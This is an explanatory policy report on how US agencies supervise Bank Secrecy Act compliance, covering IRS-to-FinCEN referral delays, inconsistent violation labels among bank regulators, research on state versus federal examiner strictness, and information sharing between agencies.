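TIGTA also estimated how much FinCEN and the IRS had given up by not fining firms for negligence. At $500 per violation, then the maximum, the 105 firms in the sample would have owed $191,500. Applied to all the closed cases, the estimate was about $33.1 million, with a range of $17.9 million to $48.3 million. The IRS objected that this assumed every violation deserved a fine and made no allowance for firms with a reasonable excuse. That is a fair objection to the total, but even with a fine for every violation, the average firm would have owed only about $1,800. At the 2025 maximum of $1,430 per negligent violation,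 the average would be around $5,200.

### The path of a referral

When an examiner finds something worse than a minor or isolated lapse, the case is supposed to go to FinCEN. Combining TIGTA's account with GAO's 2009 description of FinCEN's side gives the following steps:

1. The examiner discusses the case with a manager, then fills in a referral form and assembles the evidence.
2. One of six IRS policy analysts reviews the package and rejects it, sends it back for more work or forwards it to FinCEN.
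3. A FinCEN compliance specialist considers how often the violation happened, how long it lasted and whether it was willful. FinCEN may then close the case, write to the firm or put the case before an internal committee.
4. If the committee agrees, FinCEN's enforcement office investigates. To seek a penalty it sends the firm a charging letter, to which the firm usually has 30 days to respond.
5. FinCEN negotiates a penalty, issues a warning or drops the case.

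GAO found that FinCEN was already slow to process referrals in 2008. Its compliance office took an average of 208 days to process referrals from all sources, and its enforcement office took another 277 days on the few that reached it. FinCEN and the IRS had not agreed on deadlines. IRS officials complained about the wait, while FinCEN officials said that IRS referrals often lacked documents. Criminal investigators also caused some delays by asking FinCEN to hold off.

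The wait delayed follow-up visits to firms with the more serious violations. IRS officials told GAO that they did not revisit a referred firm to see whether it had fixed its problems until FinCEN had decided what to do, because they feared harming a possible penalty case. A firm with violations too minor to refer could get a follow-up visit at any time.

The IRS also made few referrals to FinCEN, with 8 in fiscal 2004, 10 in fiscal 2005, and about 50 in fiscal years 2006 through 2008. Those 50 were roughly 7 percent of the 687 that FinCEN received from all regulators in those three years, even though the IRS was responsible for most of the firms.

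After GAO's audit, the two agencies drew up a plan to improve referrals and sent guidance to examiners in June 2011. The plan does not seem to have solved the problem. IRS examiners made 116 referrals in fiscal years 2014 through 2016, about one for every 200 reviews, and TIGTA traced where each of them stood at the end of 2017:

| Status at the end of 2017 | Referrals |
|---|---|
| Rejected by IRS analysts | 20 |
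| Sent back to the examiner | 15 |
| Still with an IRS analyst | 1 |
| At FinCEN, undecided | 49 |
| FinCEN took no action | 12 |
| FinCEN sent a warning letter | 11 |
| FinCEN imposed a penalty | 6 |
| FinCEN declined or returned the case | 2 |

Much of the delay came before FinCEN saw the case. The IRS could supply usable dates for only 80 of the 116 referrals. In 61 of those 80, the policy analyst took more than 180 days, with an average of 508. One examiner knew of a review that had lasted four years. FinCEN was no quicker, and at least 19 cases had been waiting there for more than two years.

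These delays can use up much of the six years that the Treasury has to impose a penalty. A case that spends 508 days with an analyst and two years at FinCEN has used about three years and five months, not counting the time before the examiner arrived. FinCEN managers told TIGTA that age was the main reason they might not pursue a referral, and that many IRS cases were already two to four years old when FinCEN received them.

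The IRS and FinCEN each had reason to complain about the other, and the IRS's staff also disagreed among themselves. Policy analysts said that examiners made too many mistakes on the forms. One examiner questioned whether the analysts' review was worth anything and pointed out that the IRS manual did not require it. The IRS had to prepare a package for outsiders because the work was divided between two agencies, but that division does not explain why checking the package took well over a year, a delay the IRS could have fixed without new powers.

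In January 2017 the IRS finally gave its analysts deadlines, including 180 business days to send a finished package to FinCEN. TIGTA said that 61 of the 80 dated cases would have missed this deadline, but it counted calendar days. Since 180 business days is more than eight months, some of those cases might have met it. The 38 that took more than a year would still have missed it. TIGTA's audit ended too soon to show whether the deadlines helped.

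Criminal enforcement was even rarer. The IRS's Bank Secrecy Act program sent 40 cases to the agency's criminal investigators over the three years. By November 2017, the investigators had turned down 25, abandoned 7 more and were still working on 5. Only 3 had reached the Justice Department, and those were still pending in February 2018. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reviewed 19 of the rejections. In 9 of them, the investigators said that federal prosecutors wanted cases that would appeal to juries and bring long sentences. In another 8, the evidence of laundering was unclear or the owner could plausibly claim not to have known the law, for instance because it was the firm's first examination.

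That last reason suggests that warning letters have some value, because a firm that has received one cannot easily claim ignorance the next time. But the letter is useful as evidence only if someone refers the second violation, and in TIGTA's sample nobody did.

### Should FinCEN keep the power to fine?

TIGTA recommended that the IRS either work with FinCEN on the authority to impose penalties or move its BSA staff to more productive work. The IRS refused, saying that FinCEN intended to keep the power so that penalties would be consistent across agencies, and that the IRS could not change the regulation itself. As of June 2026, the regulation still left these penalties to FinCEN.

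FinCEN's managers had given TIGTA the same reason, and said that it applied to small penalties too. The argument has some merit, because if the IRS set its own penalties, a money transmitter might pay far more or far less than a securities broker for the same failure. An office that sees cases from every industry can better judge the right penalty for a serious violation, especially when the fine could put a small firm out of business.

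The IRS's record with another set of fines also gives some reason for caution. The same examiners enforce the tax code's cash-reporting rule for car dealers and other ordinary businesses, which the IRS can fine for violations. In 56 of the 78 such cases that TIGTA sampled, the examiner had not given the business the standard leaflet on taxpayer rights. Some businesses paid their fines on the spot without being told they could appeal. The IRS did not require examiners to provide the leaflet until June 2017.

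For small penalties, though, the consistency argument is weak. FinCEN imposed no negligence penalties in the three years, so there was no pattern of small fines for the IRS to disrupt. Treatment already differs between industries because bank regulators can impose their own fines. FinCEN could also set a fixed scale of fines for common violations and let the IRS apply it, keeping the willful cases for itself. This arrangement would have a precedent, as the Treasury has let the IRS impose penalties for unreported foreign accounts since 2003.

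The cash-reporting cases show that IRS examiners would use the power to impose penalties. They did so in 1,733 of 3,507 cases, or 49 percent. The penalties totaled $10.3 million, against labor costs of $12.8 million. Most were modest, averaging about $650 per penalized business in TIGTA's sample. TIGTA did not report how often those businesses violated the rules again, so it is plausible but unproven that small fines would work better than letters.

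### Firms with an examiner but few examinations

Most of the IRS's visits were to small shops. Its database for fiscal years 2014 through 2016 shows about 8,300 closed reviews of check cashers, another 8,300 of agents for money transmitters and 4,400 of businesses selling money orders and similar products. It shows 204 reviews of the money transmitters themselves, although there are far fewer of these. The IRS planned three reviews of insurance companies in those years, but the database shows none.

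Dealers in precious metals and jewels also had BSA duties by the end of 2006, with the IRS as their examiner, but GAO found that the IRS had no tested way of deciding which jewelers to visit. The IRS still had no count of these dealers in 2009. It later began reviewing them and closed 161 reviews in fiscal years 2014 through 2016, though it had planned only 33. Without a reliable count of dealers, it is impossible to say what share of the industry those reviews covered.

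FinCEN's 2013 guidance immediately made the IRS the examiner of cryptocurrency exchanges, but the IRS did not give them a category in its annual plan until fiscal 2016. The IRS's database shows 8 completed reviews for fiscal years 2014 through 2016. That number is uncertain because staff could change a firm's category when they closed a case, and the IRS's performance reports show fewer reviews. The IRS planned 12 reviews for fiscal 2017 and completed 6.

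The IRS had plenty of virtual-currency cases to review. In August 2017 its database listed 115 available cases, 96 of which had not yet been selected. TIGTA had recommended in September 2016 that the IRS include its BSA staff in planning its approach to virtual currency. The IRS agreed, but had not done so eleven months later. Its tax side was more active. In 2017 it won a court case to obtain customer records from Coinbase, an exchange with 5.9 million customers, after showing that only about 900 taxpayers a year were reporting bitcoin transactions on the relevant form.

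Extending the law to these firms took much less time than examining any of them under it. The IRS's Bank Secrecy Act staff shrank in both fiscal 2015 and 2016.

### Firms with no program to examine

A few kinds of bank, such as state-chartered credit unions with private deposit insurance, have no federal financial regulator. The IRS was responsible for examining these credit unions under the BSA, and a customer identification rule already covered some of the banks in this group. But FinCEN's 2002 suspension of the requirement to have a compliance program lasted until 2020 for these banks. Check cashers had to run such a program throughout those 18 years.

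Investment advisers manage money for wealthy people, pension funds and private investment funds. The SEC already inspects many of them under securities law, but the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) has not required them to run anti-money-laundering programs or report suspicious activity, so SEC examiners have had no such duties to check. FinCEN's postponed rule would impose those duties. If it takes effect in January 2028, it will come more than 26 years after the USA PATRIOT Act. Banks and brokers partly cover the gap, because they have BSA duties and advisers' clients usually move their money through them. But a bank may see only the name of a fund, while the adviser knows who invested in it.

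The newest case is issuers of stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Under FinCEN's existing approach, an issuer that exchanges its coins for dollars would generally count as a money transmitter, so the IRS would examine it. In April 2026, PolicyRisk's *New Rules Proposed to Fight Money Laundering Better* (2026), a digest of federal rules, listed a Treasury proposal to treat these issuers much like banks and require them to have anti-money-laundering and sanctions programs. The Treasury took comments until June 9, 2026. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 law on stablecoins, places issuers under federal bank regulators or, for some smaller issuers, state regulators. Those agencies can impose penalties under their own laws, a power the IRS still lacks over ordinary cryptocurrency exchanges.

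## Do state and federal examiners hold firms to the same standard?

State and federal examiners now follow much the same procedures when they check a bank's BSA compliance, but they do not always judge the same problem the same way. In 2004, about a third of state banking departments did not check BSA compliance, and the federal bank regulators gave different labels to similar failures. A shared manual and a joint enforcement policy have since narrowed these differences, though much still depends on the examiner's judgment. Federal examiners were stricter than state examiners with the same banks in the most careful comparison of the two, but it covers general bank ratings rather than BSA findings.

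### Similar problems, different labels

In an audit published in April 2006, GAO compared how the five federal bank regulators then in existence examined for BSA compliance. They included the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which supervised savings institutions until Congress abolished it after the 2008 financial crisis. GAO's staff read the files of 138 examinations from between January 2000 and June 2004 in which examiners had found BSA violations. They took 30 from each regulator except the Federal Reserve, which had only 18 usable files.

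Examiners generally called a problem a "violation" if the institution had broken the BSA or its rules, and a "deficiency" if its compliance program was weak but broke no rule. They also used the terms "weaknesses", "exceptions" and "apparent violations", and Federal Reserve officials said that several of these terms could mean the same thing. GAO found at least eight instances, involving 17 institutions, in which examiners had cited similar problems differently.

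Several of these concerned the independent testing that every BSA program must include. Federal Reserve examiners found a deficiency at a bank that had skipped a scheduled audit and had not tested its program every year at all 15 of its branches. OTS and FDIC examiners cited violations at other institutions that had failed to carry out independent testing. Federal Reserve examiners also found a deficiency where a bank's internal audit had missed serious weaknesses, while FDIC examiners found a violation where an audit lacked independence and left some areas untested.

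These cases are similar rather than identical. A bank that tests some of its branches is arguably doing better than one that tests none, and GAO did not say that any of the labels was wrong. It also warned that its sample was too small to represent all examinations. But the regulators' written guidance made inconsistency likely, because each of them told its examiners something different:

| Regulator | Guidance on what counted as a violation |
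|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | None in writing beyond the law and regulations |
| FDIC | Serious, systemic or repeated weaknesses, but not an isolated one that leaves the program effective |
| OCC | Program deficiencies combined with aggravating factors, such as highly suspicious activity |
| OTS | Systemic or other significant failure to file currency reports, plus a list of other serious problems |
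| NCUA | No distinction between deficiencies and violations; examiners decide whether a violation is significant |

NCUA officials said they would record a violation if an institution had a sound procedure but had never written it down. A Federal Reserve official said its examiners would not, but would tell the bank to put the procedure in writing.

The OCC reviewed its own work and found that its examiners had treated violations of its BSA program rule inconsistently. In November 2004 it revised its guidance to make clear that the law requires a cease-and-desist order for such a violation. Under that policy, an OCC examiner who writes "violation" instead of "deficiency" may be committing the agency to a public order against the bank.

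Figures the regulators sent to FinCEN for fiscal 2005 also differ widely. The enforcement actions include informal ones, such as a letter in which a bank promises to fix a problem.

| Regulator | BSA examinations | Violations | Violations per 100 examinations | Enforcement actions per 100 examinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDIC | 2,525 | 2,576 | 102 | 7 |
| Federal Reserve | 680 | 97 | 14 | 8 |
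| NCUA | 4,715 | 4,754 | 101 | 39 |
| OCC | 1,530 | 405 | 26 | 3 |
| OTS | 722 | 514 | 71 | 4 |

The most useful comparison is between the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, because both supervise state-chartered banks. The FDIC cited about seven times as many violations per examination, yet the two agencies took enforcement action about equally often. This suggests that they differed more in what they cited as a violation than in how often they took enforcement action. The evidence is not conclusive, because they supervised different banks and may not have counted violations in the same way. FinCEN officials also cautioned that the totals did not explain why violations were occurring.

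### What the shared manual and the joint statement settled

The regulators and FinCEN published their common examination manual on June 30, 2005, during GAO's audit. The manual's clearest effect was on transaction testing, in which the examiner checks a sample of transactions instead of relying on the bank's written policies. Before the manual, the Federal Reserve required some testing in every examination, and GAO found it documented in 17 of the 18 Federal Reserve files. The OCC required it at large banks. The FDIC, the OTS and the NCUA let examiners decide, and the files for smaller institutions contained less of it.

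The manual required examiners at all five agencies to test transactions at every institution, however low its risk. If they tested transactions while reviewing the bank's own audit, they had to include some that the auditor had not tested. Examiners from some agencies had previously been free to retest only the auditor's sample, which could confirm the auditor's accuracy but might not reveal what the auditor had missed.

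The manual also gave examiners one method for judging a bank's risk and one list of questions about its auditor, such as whether the auditor was independent and qualified. Previously, each regulator had used a different list. The regulators trained federal and state examiners together on the new procedures and committed to updating the manual at least once a year.

Examiners still had to decide how risky a bank was and how many transactions to test. The manual also set no common terms for the problems they found. GAO recommended that FinCEN and the regulators study whether a uniform classification system was feasible, and the agencies supported the recommendation in a joint letter. But NCUA officials thought it more important for each regulator to have flexibility, because the regulators supervised different kinds of institution. Federal Reserve officials said that consistency mattered more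 for violations than for the words used to describe lesser problems.

In July 2007 the bank regulators agreed on a joint statement about when the law requires a cease-and-desist order. A bank should receive one if it has no adequate written program, does not carry out its program, has a program with defects serious enough to make it ineffective, or has failed to correct a substantial problem that examiners reported earlier. Isolated or technical faults generally do not qualify. The regulators updated the statement in August 2020 but kept these main grounds for an order.

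Bank regulators told GAO for its 2009 audit that the statement had made enforcement more transparent and better coordinated. The statement gave them a common test for the most important decision, but each regulator applies it separately. If a bank has failed to investigate a third of its automated alerts about unusual transactions, its regulator must decide whether that is a defect in an otherwise working program or proof that the program does not work, and two regulators could follow the statement faithfully and reach different answers.

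Before 1994, the Treasury was so slow to impose BSA penalties that it often ran out of time to bring a case. Congress therefore directed the Treasury to delegate the power to fine banks under the BSA to the bank regulators, which already had experience with fines under banking law. The Treasury never did so. FinCEN officials told GAO in 2006 that this was partly because they found it hard to write a delegation that would keep enforcement consistent, and that the USA PATRIOT Act had made this harder by covering new industries.

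FinCEN officials saw no serious harm in the failure to delegate, because the bank regulators could fine banks anyway. FinCEN itself imposed penalties in 11 cases from 2000 through 2005, and from 2004 it more often imposed them jointly with the bank's regulator. Joint action helps keep the largest penalties consistent, but it doesn't affect how examiners handle the thousands of lesser problems they settle with the bank's managers, often by getting an oral promise to fix them.

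### Meetings of all the regulators

The manual and the joint statement covered banks, savings institutions and credit unions. Securities regulators, futures regulators and the IRS used separate procedures for the same law. GAO noted in 2009 that they had no regular private meeting with the bank regulators to compare procedures.

The bank regulators already had a working group on the BSA that included FinCEN and the state bank supervisors. After GAO's audit, the regulators invited the SEC, the CFTC and the IRS to join the group's meetings once a quarter, starting in April 2009, according to GAO's later record of how the agencies responded to its recommendations.

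GAO had also suggested including the self-regulatory organizations in the meetings. The SEC asked for FINRA to be admitted and began inviting bank regulators to its own quarterly meetings with FINRA. The CFTC declined to propose the futures self-regulators, for two reasons. It worried that a federal advisory committee law might restrict their access to the meetings. It also knew of no way under the BSA to punish a self-regulator that leaked a suspicious activity report, and the agencies had discussed details of particular reports at earlier meetings.

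The CFTC's caution left the people who do most futures examinations outside the main forum. Quarterly meetings are also a limited way to make standards consistent, because an IRS official can learn how the OCC tests a bank's alerts, but neither agency has to change its practice.

### State examinations of banks

A 1994 law encouraged state banking departments to alternate with the FDIC or the Federal Reserve in examining state-chartered banks, so that a bank would not have to be examined twice in the same year. Banks are examined every 12 months, or every 18 months if they are smaller and in good condition. On an alternating schedule, such a smaller bank therefore sees a federal examiner about once every three years.

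Taking turns works only if state and federal examiners check the same things, and they often did not both check BSA compliance. In July 2004 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), which represents the state banking departments, surveyed its members and found that 35 departments examined for BSA compliance and at least 15 did not. The FDIC's inspector general had reached a similar conclusion that March after reading 72 examination reports from state departments, 45 of which did not specifically address the BSA.

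CSBS officials told GAO for its 2006 audit that some state departments believed their job was to check a bank's soundness and its compliance with state law, and that the BSA was a federal matter. Tight state budgets also played a part, and some states put the fees that banks paid for examinations into general funds instead of spending them on examiners.

The 1986 law that requires federal bank regulators to review BSA procedures at every examination does not bind the states. When a state examination replaced a federal one, the BSA review could therefore be missed, a gap that neither supervisor had intended. An FDIC official told GAO that the agency reviewed banks for BSA compliance every 36 months on average.

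The FDIC closed the gap in May 2004 by telling its examiners to carry out their own BSA review alongside any state examination that did not include one. The states also changed quickly, which their officials attributed to concern about terrorist financing after September 11. Georgia and Louisiana began examining for BSA compliance during 2004, Virginia in September 2004, and Delaware in January 2005. By November 2005, 45 state banking departments were doing so.

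State examiners mostly used the federal procedures, and many learned them from federal examiners, through courses or by accompanying them on examinations. So within about two years, the states went from having widely different policies on whether to check BSA compliance to using broadly the same method. But state examiners told GAO that they tested transactions to varying degrees, mainly depending on the bank's risk.

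### State examinations of money services businesses

States work with the IRS, rather than the bank regulators, to supervise money transmitters and check cashers. Nearly every state licenses money transmitters, largely to make sure customers' money reaches its destination. A transmitter needs a license in each state where it does business, so a national company can have several dozen state supervisors as well as the IRS.

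Because the IRS and the states did not fully coordinate their schedules, one shop could receive two examinations in a year while another received none. After GAO's 2009 audit criticized the lack of coordination, the IRS completed a process for joint examinations with the states in May 2011. The process included standard forms for requesting documents beforehand and for recording findings, which should make state and federal results easier to compare. GAO considered its recommendation fulfilled once the process existed, so its follow-up does not show how often the IRS and the states used the process.

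Congress went further in 2014 with the Money Remittances Improvement Act, which allows the Treasury to rely on state examinations of money services businesses and some other nonbank firms. The state must either require those firms to comply with the BSA or have authority to examine them for compliance. In principle this could free the IRS to visit firms that no state examines, but the law does not require the Treasury to rely on the states.

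The states have meanwhile coordinated among themselves. Examiners from several states can examine a large money transmitter as one team, and the other states that license it can accept the results. The company then has to answer the same questions fewer times, and the states can more easily act together when they find a serious problem.

State regulators reached joint settlements with two payment companies in 2025. In January, 48 of them settled with Block, which runs Cash App, over failures in its anti-money-laundering program. Block agreed to pay $80 million, hire an independent consultant to review the program, and correct the problems. In July, six states reached a $4.2 million settlement with the American arm of Wise, an international money-transfer company, over weaknesses in its program.

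These cases show that the states can punish BSA-related failures at firms that the IRS cannot fine. The Block settlement alone was nearly three times the $29.0 million in penalties for willful violations that FinCEN assessed over the three years of TIGTA's audit. But Block and Wise are large companies with licenses across the country, which gives many states a reason to share examinations of them. A check casher with a single shop deals with one state at most, and some states may give such shops little attention.

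### State and federal ratings of the same banks

Shared procedures don't guarantee that state and federal examiners are equally strict. Their strictness is hard to compare because banks choose whether to have a state or national charter. If state-chartered banks receive better marks, they may be better banks, or their examiners may be more lenient.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*) gets around this problem by using the fact that state and federal examiners take turns. The schedule determines which examiner visits next regardless of the bank's condition, so a bank should be in no worse shape, on average, when the federal examiner arrives than when the state examiner does. If its ratings still fall under federal examiners and recover under state ones, the difference must come from the examiners.

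In the manuscript of that article, Agarwal and colleagues (2013) used confidential records of bank examinations from 1996 through 2010 to study the CAMELS rating. The rating scores a bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A worse rating can raise the price of a bank's deposit insurance and make it harder to win approval for a merger. Banks take part in the rotation only if their last rating was 1 or 2, so the study compares how examiners treated banks that had recently been healthy.

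Federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades and state examiners made 38 percent. The gap was wider for downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, of which federal examiners made 69 percent. State examiners were somewhat more likely to raise a rating, making 55 percent of the upgrades. The two federal agencies also differed from each other:

| Banks examined in turn by the state and | Federal share of downgrades | Federal share of upgrades |
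|---|---|---|
| the Federal Reserve | 73% | 35% |
| the FDIC | 60% | 46% |
| either agency | 62% | 45% |

The abstract says federal examiners downgraded banks "almost twice as frequently" as state examiners. That is somewhat high for all banks together, where 62 to 38 is a ratio of about 1.6, although the ratio for the more serious downgrades is above two. The difference per visit was also small in absolute terms. Over a bank's first two visits in the rotation, the average rating worsened by about 0.07 of a point under the federal examiner and improved by about 0.05 under the state examiner. Most examinations by either examiner left the rating unchanged.

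The gap appeared in all six parts of the rating and was largest for management, where examiners have the most discretion. Banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned lower returns after a federal examination than after a state one. Some began adjusting their accounts in the six months before federal examiners were due, which suggests that they expected stricter treatment.

#### Were the states too lenient or the federal agencies too harsh?

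Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the stricter federal ratings were also more accurate by looking at what happened to the banks later. Banks were more likely to get into serious trouble if federal examiners had previously rated them much more harshly than state examiners had. A one-standard-deviation increase in that gap, which is a fairly large difference between banks, went with a 40 percent higher chance of serious trouble. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures. This is evidence that the states missed real problems, but it doesn't prove that their leniency caused the failures. The published abstract says that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective, whereas the manuscript's abstract said that it does.

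They also compared the rotation with the earlier arrangement, in which both supervisors examined each bank every time. After the rotation began, the banks' ratings improved relative to those of similar national banks and savings institutions, whose supervision had not changed. The banks spent less on dealing with examiners, but they also reported fewer bad loans and held slightly less capital. The rotation thus seems to have reduced duplication partly by having the stricter supervisor examine banks less often.

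State supervisors strongly disputed the first version of the study, a working paper from January 2012. CSBS (2012) wrote to the researchers that state and federal examiners talk to each other throughout the process, whichever is in charge. In a joint examination they settle the rating together, so it makes little sense to credit it to one agency. Supervisors can also change a rating between examinations, and often did during the financial crisis.

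These are fair criticisms of how neatly the researchers divided the ratings between agencies, but they don't explain the pattern very well. If state and federal examiners had agreed on every rating, the ratings would not have depended on whose turn it was to examine the bank. Agarwal and colleagues also report that their results stayed the same when they left out the larger FDIC-supervised banks, where most of the joint examinations took place.

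CSBS argued more convincingly that the harsher rating is not necessarily the right one. State examiners know local conditions and may have good reason to expect a struggling bank to recover. CSBS also pointed out that federal regulators could be lenient, especially with the largest banks. In November 2008 the OCC still gave Citigroup a middling 3 for liquidity (its ability to pay what it owed on time), even though it was close to having to shut the group's national banks. The head of the OCC said the rating took account of the government rescue then under discussion. The FDIC's chairman replied that her agency did not rate other banks that way, so the two federal agencies were using the same scale differently.

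#### Why state examiners might be more lenient

Agarwal and colleagues considered three explanations and found the most support for the idea that state supervisors care more about the local economy, since a harsh rating can lead a bank to close or cut its lending. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal ratings was about 50 percent wider. A one-standard-deviation fall in house price growth widened it by about 20 percent. State examiners were thus more lenient in downturns, when banks were more likely to be in trouble.

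A lack of resources also seemed to matter. States that spent a larger share of their budgets on training, or whose examiners had more experience, gave ratings closer to the federal ones. Neither the number of examiners per bank nor the size of the budget relative to the banks' assets made a clear difference, so hiring more staff may not make ratings more consistent.

The third possibility was regulatory capture, meaning that banks had too much influence over their state supervisors. The working-paper version of *Inconsistent Regulators* had listed capture as a partial explanation, a claim CSBS called insulting and unsupported. By 2013 the researchers had concluded that their data did not support corruption as a cause. State ratings were no more lenient in states with more corruption convictions. Examiners were stricter in states where more of them went on to jobs in finance, the opposite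 of what one would expect if they were going easy on future employers.

The researchers took this last result as a sign that better examiners are both stricter and more employable. That is plausible, but they used the same job-move data to measure examiners' quality and to test for corruption. If some examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job while others were hired for their skill, the two effects could partly cancel out.

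#### How far this applies to the BSA

The study measured banks' general ratings, not BSA findings. A BSA failure can affect the management part of the rating, but the data don't show how often it did. This evidence alone doesn't show that state examiners miss more BSA violations than federal ones.

Some of the causes seem more likely than others to affect BSA examinations too. Poor training would plausibly weaken a BSA examination as much as a review of loans. Concern for the local economy may matter less, because telling a bank to file its missing reports rarely threatens its survival. But it could matter where a stricter program would turn away many of a bank's most profitable customers.

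### Choosing a charter to get a more lenient supervisor

If some supervisors are stricter than others, banks may have a reason to choose between them. A bank picks its main supervisor when it picks its charter, and it can later convert to another.

The choice of charter could reward leniency because some supervisors are funded by the banks they supervise. State banking departments pay for examinations with fees from banks, whereas the FDIC and the Federal Reserve do not charge for theirs. If a bank changes its charter after a harsh examination, the old supervisor loses the fees and the new one gains them. Supervisors may therefore go easier on all their banks to keep them. Arthur Burns, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned in 1974 of a "competition in laxity". Defenders of the system reply that competition discourages unnecessary rules and lets a bank leave an unreasonable supervisor.

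The case of the mortgage lender Countrywide seems to fit Burns's warning. In 2007 it changed its charter and moved to the OTS. Agarwal and colleagues recount that the commission that later investigated the financial crisis linked the move to the OCC's closer scrutiny of Countrywide's property appraisals and the Federal Reserve's dislike of some of its riskier loans. They also found that the leniency of a state's examiners was related to banks' decisions to enter the state or relocate there. Earlier research they cite, by Richard Rosen and Marcelo Rezende, likewise suggests that banks look for more lenient supervisors.

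However, banks in the rotation study rarely changed charter or location, and they did so no more often under federal examiners than under state ones. Banks also choose charters for reasons unrelated to leniency. Small banks tend to prefer state charters because the fees are lower and the application is simpler, while banks that want branches in many states tend to prefer national charters. Banks do seem to take supervisors into account, but it is unclear how many choose one mainly because it is lenient.

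For BSA compliance, a bank has less to gain from switching charters. A bank that moves to a state charter still faces the FDIC or the Federal Reserve, and the FDIC now examines BSA compliance when the state does not. FinCEN can fine the bank under any charter. A money transmitter cannot easily choose its supervisor by moving its headquarters, because it needs a license in each state where it has customers.

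A payments company can gain more by avoiding a bank charter. Examiners review a bank's BSA compliance every 12 or 18 months, whereas the IRS seldom visits a money transmitter. The company might have many other reasons not to become a bank, such as capital requirements, but this difference in federal BSA supervision is much larger than any that researchers have measured between state and federal bank examiners.

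## What information fails to pass between the agencies?

Divided supervision depends on three exchanges of information. FinCEN needs to know what examiners find, examiners need the reports that firms send to FinCEN, and both need to know whether those reports helped to solve crimes. Findings about banks have reached FinCEN fairly regularly since 2004, although examiners withheld some by labeling them as less serious. Most supervisors can now search the reports, but some waited years for access, and the main self-regulator for futures firms was still applying for it in 2020. Law enforcement agencies rarely send back the results of criminal cases, mainly because they do not record which reports they used.

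| Information | Who holds it | Who needs it | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination findings | Financial regulators, the IRS and the states | FinCEN | Late agreements, inconsistent labels, state consent |
| BSA reports | FinCEN | Examiners | Slow paperwork, worries about giving private bodies access |
| Results of criminal cases | Investigators and prosecutors | FinCEN, examiners and the firms that file reports | Nobody collects the data consistently |

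### The 2004 agreement on examination findings

On September 30, 2004, FinCEN and the five federal bank regulators of the time agreed on what the regulators' periodic reports should contain. Their agreement, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Memorandum of Understanding*, treats routine figures and serious cases differently. CSBS's *Letter Agreement Regarding the Provision of Jointly Held Confidential Supervisory Information* (2005) records the date of the agreement.

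For routine work, FinCEN gets mostly totals. Within 45 days of the end of each quarter, a regulator reports how many BSA examinations it conducted, how many banks it cited, what kinds of violation it found and what enforcement action it took. Once a year it also describes its examination schedule, staffing, training and reliance on state examiners.

For serious cases, FinCEN gets the name of the bank and the details. The agreement counts any of these as a "significant" violation or deficiency:

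- a systemic or pervasive weakness in the bank's compliance program
- systemic or pervasive failures in reporting or recordkeeping
- a failure to respond to earlier warnings about such problems, or a continuing history of them, even if the new problems differ from the old
- a single violation that is more than technical and shows willful or reckless disregard for the BSA, or creates a substantial risk of money laundering or terrorist financing

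Suppose OCC examiners find that a bank has not tested its program for three years, and the OCC cites the bank in a letter dated March 1. The OCC must notify FinCEN by March 31. It must also send the relevant parts of the examination report within 30 days of completing the report. If the OCC decides on June 1 to seek a public order, it must tell FinCEN by July 1 or before the order becomes public, whichever comes first. If the bank then fails to make the required changes, FinCEN learns of it in a quarterly update.

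FinCEN can also ask for the BSA portions of any other examination report, which the regulator must supply within 15 days, or for the examiners' working papers, which may take 45 days. But the quarterly totals do not show which banks had the lesser violations, so FinCEN needs some other reason to ask about a particular bank.

In return, FinCEN promised to combine the regulators' figures each quarter, tell each regulator which of its banks FinCEN was thinking of penalizing, and use BSA reports to help regulators spot banks with weak programs.

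### Did the regulators keep to it?

FinCEN officials told GAO for its 2009 audit that the bank regulators had made good-faith efforts to comply with the agreement and had sent their reports on time. The regulators said the agreement had improved their records. The FDIC, for example, standardized how it collected BSA data to fill in the quarterly returns.

The agencies also coordinated better on fines. Before the agreement, the OCC had waited more than a year to penalize Riggs Bank jointly with FinCEN. OCC officials said FinCEN had since become much quicker. The Federal Reserve said every BSA-related fine it had imposed since 2004 had coincided with one from FinCEN.

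These accounts came from the agencies that had signed the agreement, and they could not reveal cases that FinCEN never heard about. The Treasury's inspector general later found some of these cases. *Termination Memorandum* (Torosian, 2016), a note from the inspector general's office to the head of the OCC, described a review of 38 banks that had undergone 101 BSA examinations from 2009 through 2011. At 9 of the banks, examiners had not cited a "pillar violation", the OCC's term for systemic or recurring deficiencies in one of the four required elements of a BSA program, so the OCC had inadvertently bypassed its duty to notify FinCEN.

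OCC examiners had no guidance on when to cite a weakness as a pillar violation and when to label it a "matter requiring attention", which requires the bank to fix the weakness but does not cite a violation. The inconsistent labels that GAO had criticized in 2006 therefore affected the statistics and could also determine whether FinCEN learned of a problem at all.

The wording of the 2004 agreement should have covered such cases, since it applies to a systemic "deficiency" as well as to a violation, but the OCC seems to have sent notices only when it issued formal citations. Any rule that requires examiners to notify FinCEN, including the advance-notice requirement that FinCEN proposed in 2026, has the same weakness if the duty depends on how the examiner labels the problem.

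The inspector general chose the sample to cover different regions, sizes and supervisory histories, so the 9 in 38 is not an estimate for all OCC banks. The sample consisted of midsize and community banks, federal branches and savings associations. In 2014 the OCC issued new guidance on pillar violations, which a Senate subcommittee had recommended in a report on the bank HSBC. The inspector general then ended the audit, four and a half years after starting it, and left it to a future audit to assess whether the new guidance worked.

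### What the regulators got back

FinCEN provided quarterly summaries under the agreement, but some bank regulators told GAO that these were of little use because they only repeated figures the regulators had supplied. The regulators wanted analysis that would help them plan examinations, such as regional patterns in suspicious activity reports and currency reports. FinCEN replied that it had to concentrate on products that several agencies could use.

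FinCEN did alert regulators to problems it noticed in firms' filings, sending them 83 such cases in 2007. Most bank regulators recalled that these cases involved technical matters, such as incomplete SARs, but FDIC officials said that some had led them to software faults affecting many institutions.

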